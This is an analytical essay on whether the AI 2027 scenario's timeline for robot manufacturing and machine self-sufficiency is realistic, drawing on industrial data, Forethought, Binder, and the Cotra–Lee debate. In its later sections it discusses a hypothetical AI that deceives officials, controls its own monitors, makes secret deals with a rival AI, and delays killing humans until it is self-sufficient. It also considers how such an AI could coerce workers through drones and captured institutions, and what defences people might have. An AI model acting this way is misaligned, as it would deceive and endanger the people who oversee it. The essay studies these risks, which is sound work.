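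Weight is too generous a measure, however. When Todd shared *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that a humanoid has more different motors and joints than a whole car and needs much more machine time per kilogram. Todd accepted that adjusting by a factor of two might be reasonable. Another reader objected to counting factories, because a car plant depends on several layers of surrounding suppliers and stops if any of them fails. They compared humanoids to surgical robots, which technicians still build largely by hand, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

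RoboFab's output so far, between 150 and 500 robots a year, supports the critics' case. Even at the rate of 500, making 12 million robots a year would take about 1.7 billion square feet of factory space, but output was low mainly because hardly anyone was ordering humanoids.

Denain and Rivière got lower numbers when they combined the limits on factories and parts than when they used historical surges. If the shock comes at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. By the end of 2030 they could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and 5–10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck and probably a very simple design. A million a month is 12 million a year, which is above the plausible range but below the level that would need unusual luck.

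Human managers might therefore reach AI 2027's figure about two years late if nearly everything went well. A sceptic interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired humanoids. The sceptic points to Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build and license enough of them. But those totals are so large that even at a steady million a month, making 100 million would take more than eight years.

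### The gears in the joints

An electric motor spins fast but with little force. A robot's leg has to move more slowly and with more force, so each joint has a reducer between the motor and the limb. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, can carry heavy loads, as in the thigh. Cycloidal reducers, in which a disc wobbles inside a ring of pins, are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, in which a thin steel cup bends so that its teeth catch those of a stiff ring, are very compact, which suits wrists and fingers.

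Denain and Rivière compared the world's current output of each part with the number a fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply | Increase needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | About 10-fold |
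| Precise joint-angle sensors | 1.25 million | About 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | Under 3-fold |

The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, so even 12 million humanoids would barely affect the supply. The limits in the table are also too high, since they assume that every part goes to humanoids. Robotic arms use the same kinds of reducers, so if Agent-5 took them all for humanoids, it would have no new arms for its factories.

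Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers fairly easily for a high-tech part. Reducers have to be accurate to micrometers, but a plant doesn't need the clean rooms that chip factories do. Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière think world output could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand exploded. The 24-fold increase is within the latter range, but it would come two years later than the AI 2027 scenario requires.

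Agent-5 might get around the shortage by designing simpler robots. A robot on wheels has no hips, knees or ankles, and a simple gripper needs far fewer gears than a hand with five fingers. Denain and Rivière note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done very precise tasks with simple grippers and better software. An AI that controlled its robots very well might also be able to use cheap gears with some play in them and correct for the errors as the robots moved. But the current version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 motorized joints per hand, and if the rest of the industry copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

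Suppose world output of reducers doubles by 2028 as planned, which is enough for a million humanoids a year. Agent-5 then designs a robot that needs half as many reducers, and doubles the output of each gear plant by running it day and night with better methods. That would allow four million robots a year, or about 330,000 a month. To reach a million a month, Agent-5 would also have to triple the number of gear plants within the year, or cut the planetary reducers in each robot from six to one. A wheeled machine might work with one, but it would still need other reducers for its arms.

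The car industry could help a lot with reducers, because it has plants that make automatic transmissions, most of which contain several sets of planetary gears. The world makes tens of millions of these transmissions a year. Robot joints need a tighter fit, so the plants would have to add better grinding and inspection. Still, the conversion would resemble Cadillac's in 1942, when the factory already made some of the hardest parts of its new product. If AI 2027's schedule is possible for humanoids, it probably depends more on transmission plants than on the assembly plants that Alexander talked about, which can't make reducers.

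### Tesla's conversion in Fremont

Tesla has been carrying out a small version of the scenario's plan at its car factory in Fremont, California. In January 2026 Musk announced that the company would stop making its two oldest models, the Model S and Model X, and use their assembly line to build Optimus robots. The last cars left the line in early May, according to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese news report. Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* reports that workers removed the old lines in 46 days. They installed a new assembly line from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for joints, batteries and other parts. Production began at the end of August, according to Habertürk's *Tesla Optimus insansı robotu Fremont fabrikasında üretime başladı*.

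So a human-run company needed a little under four months to go from its last cars to its first robots. That is about twice as long as Cadillac took to switch to tanks, but much less time than retooling usually takes. But Tesla must have ordered much of the equipment long before May. A government that decided in mid-2028 to convert 20 factories would have to wait for equipment makers to fill 20 such orders.

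Getting from the first robots to large numbers is taking longer. Musk expected output to be extremely slow at first, because Optimus has about 10,000 different parts and the production process is new. In October Tesla told shareholders that it had built its first production-quality robots. Infobae's *Tesla comienza a fabricar robots Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla hasn't disclosed how many. The company still plans to change the robots' design and assembly.

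Musk wants to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Ámbito's *No es un auto eléctrico* reports that Musk told investors this would take at least a year, and his schedules for Optimus have slipped before. That rate is about a million a year, twice as many humanoids as the world's supply of reducers allowed when Denain and Rivière wrote. Tesla is presumably setting up its own lines for making joints to get around that limit.

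If Tesla succeeds, it will have taken about 23 months to go from announcement to full output. At three times that speed it would take under eight months, and at five times, under five. Tesla's example is better evidence for AI 2027 than Willow Run because the product is a humanoid robot and the building is a car factory. But the zones would need about twelve such lines, and Tesla had been developing Optimus since 2021.

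### A 60-fold rise

The effect of a speed-up is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year when the buildout begins, as in Denain and Rivière's example, and needs to make 12 million. This is a 60-fold rise. If output multiplies by *m* every year, the time it takes in years is

t = ln 60 / ln m

This gives about 2.7 years with synthetic rubber's multiplier of 4.65, and about 4 years with the fighters' 2.8. The table below is only an illustration of what happens if an AI does the same work three or five times as fast.

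| Wartime example | Human speed | Three times faster | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | 32 months | 10.7 months | 6.4 months |
| Fighters | 48 months | 15.9 months | 9.5 months |

If the buildout starts in mid-2028, none of the four sped-up cases is quick enough for December 2028, although the fastest misses by only a couple of weeks. If Agent-5 can start in December 2027, when it first advises senior officials, three of the four are in time. Agent-5 could use the extra months to choose factories, order machine tools and persuade private investors, even before the military agrees to anything. The starting date therefore matters about as much as the choice between three and five.

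The time needed also depends on the starting output. If Tesla met its target and the world was already making a million humanoids a year, output would have to rise only twelvefold to reach a million a month. At five times the fighters' pace, that would take less than six months.

The illustration leaves out that new factories produce nothing until they are ready. Smooth growth at five times the rubber industry's pace would double output about every month, a 2,000-fold increase in a year. Real output would probably stay flat for several months and then jump as a group of plants opened together. If that group opened in January 2029, the zones would fall far short of the forecast in December 2028 and exceed it by spring.

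### Workers who take instructions from an AI

Nobody has measured how much a superintelligence would speed up a factory buildout. Alexander guesses a factor of three, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess five, and Todd guesses anywhere from two to ten. Forethought has made the most detailed attempt to work it out, but it calls its note rough and says it isn't very confident in the conclusions.

Forethought's argument begins with human workers, because good robots would be scarce at first. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what they did and advise each of them in real time. The AI would also coordinate large projects and improve whole factories. Forethought estimates that better direction would make individual workers about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management would triple output, which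 is roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI and moved to manual work would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds down to tenfold, within a few years.

If this is right, AI direction could easily supply enough labor for the robot factories, which need only a small part of the economy. But not all three factors apply to a buildout that lasts a few months.

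The gain for individual workers might be larger than Forethought expects. Most people in an established factory already know their jobs, but almost nobody does in a new one, such as Willow Run in 1942. A worker whose glasses show where each bolt goes could be useful on the first day. But some of the difference between an average worker and an excellent one comes from strength, dexterity or patience, which instructions can't supply.

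The factor of three for management seems too high for the companies that would matter most. Top firms are better than average partly because they have better machines, and large car and electronics plants are probably close to the top already. An AI would find more to improve among their small suppliers, some of which still plan production on spreadsheets. Better management may help most at those suppliers anyway, since gears and sensors are the likely bottlenecks.

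Extra workers would help less. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If every plant had as many workers for its size as RoboFab plans to have, running them would take nearly 800,000. American manufacturing employs more than 12 million people, so hiring even that many seems possible with the salaries AI 2027 describes. The parts makers would need many more people, but doubling the workers at a grinding machine won't double the number of gears it makes.

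The possible speedup also depends on how much of the work an AI can't hurry. Suppose an AI does all the planning, design, negotiation and correction of mistakes ten times as fast as people do, while physical work such as building machines, transporting goods and hardening steel goes at its usual speed. If physical work took up a quarter of the time in a human-run project, the whole project would go about three times as fast. For the project to go five times as fast, physical work could take up no more than about a ninth of that time. At Willow Run, tooling alone probably took up more than a ninth. An AI can shorten physical work too, for example by adding night shifts or designing a robot with fewer parts, so this isn't a strict limit. But a threefold speedup looks much easier to defend than a fivefold one.

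Forethought is more cautious than AI 2027 on this point. It guesses that superhuman control would cut the doubling time of self-reproducing physical capital by a factor of two to four. It also says that producing millions of humanoids would take years even after somebody develops a perfect one. The AI Futures Project says it basically agrees with Forethought's treatment of the subject, yet its own schedule has production reaching a million robots a month within about a year.

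### Chinese and American factories

AI 2027 gives the United States the better AI. In early 2028, DeepCent's system is only mildly superhuman, while Agent-5 is further ahead. China has the better factories, which may matter more in this part of the scenario than a few months' lead in AI.

A Chinese company can build a new plant as fast as an American one can retool an old one, so it isn't limited to existing car factories. China also makes more than 30 million vehicles a year, about three times as many as the United States. In 2024 its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than half the world total, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. The Chinese company Unitree makes around 40 percent of the world's four-legged robots. Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of a basic model to about $1,600, more than 90 percent below what the American company Boston Dynamics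 charges.

The suppliers matter even more than the assembly plants. In China, the companies that make gears, motors and finished robots are often in the same cluster of towns as their customers. If a gear fails in testing, an engineer can bring a new one over the same day. Companies in the United States are farther apart. Agent-5 could make up for some of that distance because its copies at the supplier and the assembler would share all their information, but parts would still take just as long to ship.

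American robot makers depend on Chinese parts, as drone makers do. Most of the strong magnets in small electric motors come from China, and when China restricted magnet exports in April 2025, Musk said the restrictions were affecting Optimus. Japan could supply some of the missing parts, since Japanese companies dominated the market for precision reducers long before Chinese companies entered it. But the United States would have to persuade Japan to put American robots ahead of its own industry, and Japanese suppliers couldn't make 20 times as many parts as they do now either.

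If the million robots a month includes both countries' output, China could make most of them. If China made 750,000 and the United States 250,000, each country's task would be roughly proportional to its car industry. Even 250,000 humanoids a month would be hard for the United States to reach by December 2028, but it's possible if Agent-5 starts early, uses a simple design and gets the transmission plants. A million from American factories alone seems very unlikely that year unless most are drones and carts. The split would also affect the race, because American generals who had approved the zones to keep up with China would learn that China was making three times as many robots.

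## How soon machines could do without people, and what a slower buildout would change

Even if the zones made a million robots in December 2028, Agent-5 would still need people to maintain its hardware and power supply. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the end of that dependence as a milestone for forecasters. She imagines that a plague kills everyone. A self-sufficient AI could still run its power plants, repair whatever broke, and make new chips from quartz it mined and refined into silicon, so that the number of AIs kept growing.

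Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. A robot that works day and night puts in about as many hours as four full-time workers, so at a million robots a month, ten months' output could match the working hours of 40 million people. But most of the zones' robots would be busy building factories. The calculation also assumes that a robot can do any job a person can, anywhere, without wearing out.

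Wear alone could greatly change the number of robots in use. If factories built a steady million a month, the population would level off at 120 million with robots that lasted ten years, 24 million with robots that lasted two years, and about 230,000 with robots that broke beyond repair after a week.

### A doubling time of about a year

The human economy doubles roughly every twenty years, while the zones double in about one. The AI Futures Project compares a car factory's weight with its yearly output, which leaves out everything that happens before the steel reaches the factory. Suppose, for illustration, that each ton of car plant depends on three tons of mines, steel mills, power stations and parts factories. A plant that made 1.5 times its own weight each year would seem able to copy itself in eight months, but the whole chain would need 32 months to produce its own weight.

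The AI Futures Project adds the condition that the factories must not run short of raw materials. It also mentions that insects can double their numbers in weeks and bacteria in hours. These examples show that physics allows much faster copying, but they are weak evidence about 2029, when the zones would still be mostly concrete and steel.

Forethought compares what factories produce with their existing buildings and machines by value instead of weight. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so at that rate they would need about two years to produce as much value as those assets were worth. Forethought thinks that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing human workers, and that better management by AI could bring the doubling time down to a year or less.

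Forethought then checks this against the price of a robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as well would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and its share of the robot's price would be ten times as high. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI would also replace expensive engineers and managers.

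Forethought's summary gives a doubling time of about a year, but the more cautious estimate in its appendix is that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The difference matters a lot for the race ending, because between December 2028 and mid-2030 an economy that doubled every year would grow to 2.8 times its size, while one that doubled every three years would grow to only 1.4 times.

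### Damon Binder's estimate

Manufacturers' buildings and machines are only part of the chain, which also includes mines and power plants. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes the rest. It combines the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

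A small example shows how this works. Suppose a workshop can build a copy of all its machines in a year. It needs electricity, though, and the power plant that supplies it contains as many machines as the workshop does. The workshop now has to copy both, so a year's output adds only half as much as the two already have. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the growth rate *g* and the doubling time *T* are

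g = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 per year

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years

Without the power plant, *g* would be 1 and the doubling time about eight months. Binder does a similar calculation for about 400 industries to find the mix that can grow fastest together. The calculation subtracts equipment that wears out and adds the robots and computers that would replace workers.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder estimates a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years if the economy reinvests everything it makes. An economy that reinvested half its output would double in about 20 months. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work but is not superintelligent, and that production methods are otherwise those of 2017. Better use of known methods, the subject of *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

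All of these figures describe an economy that already has the right industries. Today's economy has too many shops and houses for this purpose and too few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder estimates that, because of the time needed to change over, energy production couldn't double in the first two years after full automation. The first doubling would probably take about four years, and the next roughly two more. Binder also estimates that the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year, whereas AI 2027's zones, at a million a month, would get there in less than two years.

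Binder also tested converting existing factories and buildings, and found that it sped up the first doubling of energy production by a few months at most. Most existing capital is either already used to make things people need or, like housing, of little use to a robot factory. Some car plants might still be converted quickly, since making robots would take only a small part of the country's industry. But the result suggests that conversion would do little to expand the power supply, which the machines would also need before they could manage without people.

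The tables can hide a bottleneck if it is small enough. A reader suggested that advanced chips would hold up growth. Binder was skeptical, because chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but conceded that a larger category might conceal the problem. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A planner could spend ten times as much on these machines and still wait years for ASML and its suppliers to expand.

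An economy could also grow at Binder's pace while still needing human workers. Binder points out that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. So a few remaining human jobs would barely slow growth, but they could still stop an AI from killing the people who did them.

A doubling time of one year may even be too slow for AI 2027. In the scenario, the robot economy starts to need its own energy and raw materials when it becomes as large as the human economy. If the zones doubled once a year, they would have to be more than a third of that size in December 2028 to reach it by mid-2030. A million robots a month, at $30,000 each, would be worth $360 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of American GDP. The zones would make many other things too, but probably not 30 times as much. The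 AI Futures Project expects trade to shorten the doubling time, but trade would have to shorten it a lot unless the machines could become self-sufficient while their economy was still fairly small.

### Repair, scattered jobs and unwritten knowledge

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. In the debate with Cotra in Asterisk, he described visiting a university six years earlier where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back.

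The same problem is worse for humanoids. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Lee thinks companies will usually prefer simpler machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest.

The remaining jobs would also be spread all over the world. Someone would have to be at a particular mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space under a house when the machine there gets stuck. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could support an AI civilization with millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions.

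His other argument is that chipmaking depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know small things about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants.

Cotra replied that robots' bodies are probably less of a problem than their brains, and that better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. She said companies would train AI on the chip workers' knowledge because chip plants can't keep up with demand. She expects general-purpose robots to do the long list of less profitable jobs, learning each new task from a textbook and some trial and error. AI might also skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves.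 Lee doesn't rule that out, but he thinks it could take decades.

A superintelligence would weaken some of Lee's arguments more than others. In his example the chip workers vanish without warning, but Agent-5 could spend years learning from them first. It already watches the zones' workers through their phones and glasses. It would need the same access in Taiwan, though, because the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips in the scenario's 2027. Kokotajlo argued in the interview with Patel that a superintelligence would also need less practice to learn the same lesson. So unwritten knowledge would probably delay Agent-5 by months or a few years rather than decades.

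The scattered jobs might be fewer than Lee thinks, because machines wouldn't need farms, hospitals or clothes. They also wouldn't need every industry from the start. Chips can run for several years, so an AI with a large stock of spares could kill its chip makers and learn to replace them before the spares ran out. It couldn't do the same to the people who supply its electricity, which it would need every second. Killing the chip makers that early would still be a big gamble, and the AI could avoid it by waiting.

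Lee's strongest argument is about repair, since thinking faster doesn't reveal how a joint will hold up after two years of dust and vibration. Engineers can wear a joint out faster in a laboratory, and Agent-5 would be better at this, but it would still have to guess which faults the test had missed.

### Four forecasts

In an April 2025 discussion with Patel, Kokotajlo asked how long it would take before the robot economy could sustain itself, so that it would keep going, perhaps a little more slowly, if every human dropped dead.

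| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumes superintelligence at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About one year | Yes, in early 2028, with a president eager to use it |
| Patel | "Maybe 2040" | Yes, the same as Kokotajlo |
| Cotra | More likely than not within ten years | No |
| Lee | A median of fifty years | No |

Patel's answer was a quick guess, and he said he would need to think about the numbers. Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as ten years versus one.

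Cotra's forecast may be closer to Kokotajlo's than it looks, because her ten years include the time to develop much better AI. If superintelligence arrived four years into that period, she would be allowing about six more to reach self-sufficiency. Lee gives less than a 10 percent chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. According to Cotra, he had also written that AI might be clever enough within ten years, so most of his fifty years must come from building, repairing and spreading the machines.

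Nobody has worked out in detail how many people each part of the AI supply chain needs, though Cotra would like somebody to do this and track how the number falls. Without such a study, Binder's figure of four years for the first doubling of energy production is probably the best starting point, since it already assumes that AI can do every job. A superintelligence might halve that time with better designs and faster construction, but it would also take time to show that the machines could repair themselves. Machines therefore seem more likely to need roughly three to eight years after superintelligence to do without people than one year.

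### Five or ten more years of needing people

If Agent-5 becomes superintelligent on schedule but needs human labor until 2033 or 2038, it might postpone the killing until then. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 already waits unusually long by human standards, because it cares more about succeeding reliably than about speed, and each month of waiting gives it more power.

A long wait could also make people less careful. In AI 2027, people who warned about AI are mocked when the disasters they predicted don't happen, and the public gets new medicines and a generous income. After ten years of this, few engineers might remember how to run a power grid without AI, and people would depend on the machines at least as much as the machines still depended on them.

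On the other hand, the AI would have to keep its secret for much longer. The United States holds one federal general election between December 2027 and mid-2030, but would hold three by the end of 2033 and five before the fall of 2038. New presidents bring in new officials, and some of them might want an independent assessment of the AI.

Even a small yearly risk of exposure can add up. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that somebody found convincing evidence against the AI, the chance of discovery would be about 23 percent over two and a half years and 65 percent over ten. But the yearly chance might be close to zero for an AI that controlled its own monitors, and it could fall as people grew more trusting. People could also find the evidence and ignore it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4.

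Other AIs might be harder to fool than people are. In the scenario, the Chinese AI recognizes Agent-5's deception because it would do the same in Agent-5's position, and the two make a secret deal. But OpenBrain's American competitors are only three to nine months behind, so within a few years several AIs could be able to recognize the deception. Agent-5 would have to make a deal with each of them or stop their makers from building them. Some might tell their makers the truth, either because they were better aligned or because they expected a reward.

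A slower buildout would also make the 2029 treaty more dangerous for the AIs. Consensus-1 comes with new hardware that both countries have to install, and the AI Futures Project admits that one side could back out partway. With fast factories the replacement might take months, but if it took years, each of the old AIs would have a long time to betray the other.

A slower buildout would also weaken the main reason for the race. A country that starts a year before its rival has twice the rival's output if industry doubles every year, but only 15 percent more if it doubles every five years. A president who could lose only 15 percent by pausing for a year might well agree to an inspection, particularly if the weapons Agent-5 had promised within months still hadn't arrived.

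If machines needed human labor until 2035, the loss of control that AI 2027 dates to the end of 2027 would be only political. For another seven years, people could still shut down the data centers if they chose to.

### Defenders with their own AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks AI 2027 underestimates human defenses. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else stays roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. If technology advances that fast, he argues, people should also have much better protection against biological weapons.

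Buterin roughly estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests with immediate results might cut it by a further factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce the spread 18-fold. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would make it hard for even measles to spread. Sensors that read the genetic sequence of any virus in the air could also detect a quietly spreading weapon before the AI triggered it.

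He doesn't expect a clean victory, and thinks a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter it from attacking. Deterrence would work best while the AI still needed people, because survivors who knew what it had done could stop maintaining its power plants. Once the machines were self-sufficient, a failed attack would do the AI much less harm.

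Buterin names three conditions for such defenses to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He is fairly optimistic about hacking, because defenders could use AI to find the faults in their software before they release it. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI to check what a smarter one tells them. He thinks it would help a lot even if only the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions had one.

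AI 2027 meets none of the three conditions. American officials take advice from copies of the AI that also handles OpenBrain's computer security, and by 2029 the two leading AIs have merged. A city that bought virus sensors from the zones would have to trust the AI that might attack it. Buterin's argument is therefore more useful as advice to keep several independent AIs than as a prediction of how the race ending would go.

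A slow buildout would both help and hurt the defenders. They couldn't count on the advanced technology predicted for 2029, and they too would have to wait for factories. But companies already make air filters and ultraviolet lamps, which are much simpler than humanoid robots, and ten years is long enough to install them in many buildings. Buterin says his arguments become more convincing the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

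### Control through institutions

An AI might not need robots to rule. In AI 2027, political institutions are so thoroughly captured by late 2029 that most people cannot resist, and leaders lead in name only. An AI in that position could keep people working in its mines and chip plants for decades. A slower buildout would therefore delay the extinction, but not necessarily the loss of control.

In a discussion with Cotra, Lee said an AI could in principle run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. In AI 2027, workers in the zones already accept nearly the same arrangement because it pays so well. Cotra worries about the period when only hundreds or thousands of human workers are still needed, because an AI could then rely on a few people it had bribed or threatened.

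The AI would also have weapons. Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military only well after AI first becomes self-sufficient. AI 2027 reverses that order. The armed forces bring in Agent-5 while people still do most of the physical work, so Agent-5 could use drones to intimidate the people who repair them.

Dictators have long ruled this way, some of them for decades, but they can fall quickly when the people who carry out their orders stop obeying. In East Germany the secret police had files on millions of people, yet the government lost control within a few weeks in the fall of 1989. Agent-5 would have far more information than the secret police did, and it could settle a strike or discredit the strike's leaders before most people had heard about it. But it would still depend on millions of people going to work every day, and any group that ran a power station or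 a chip plant could do it serious damage by refusing to work.

Binder similarly argues that human governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them, while rulers with enough oil money can often ignore their people. Full automation could put every government in that position. Until then, people would keep some power over whoever governed them, including an AI, though they would be unlikely to use it against an AI they still regarded as a helpful adviser.
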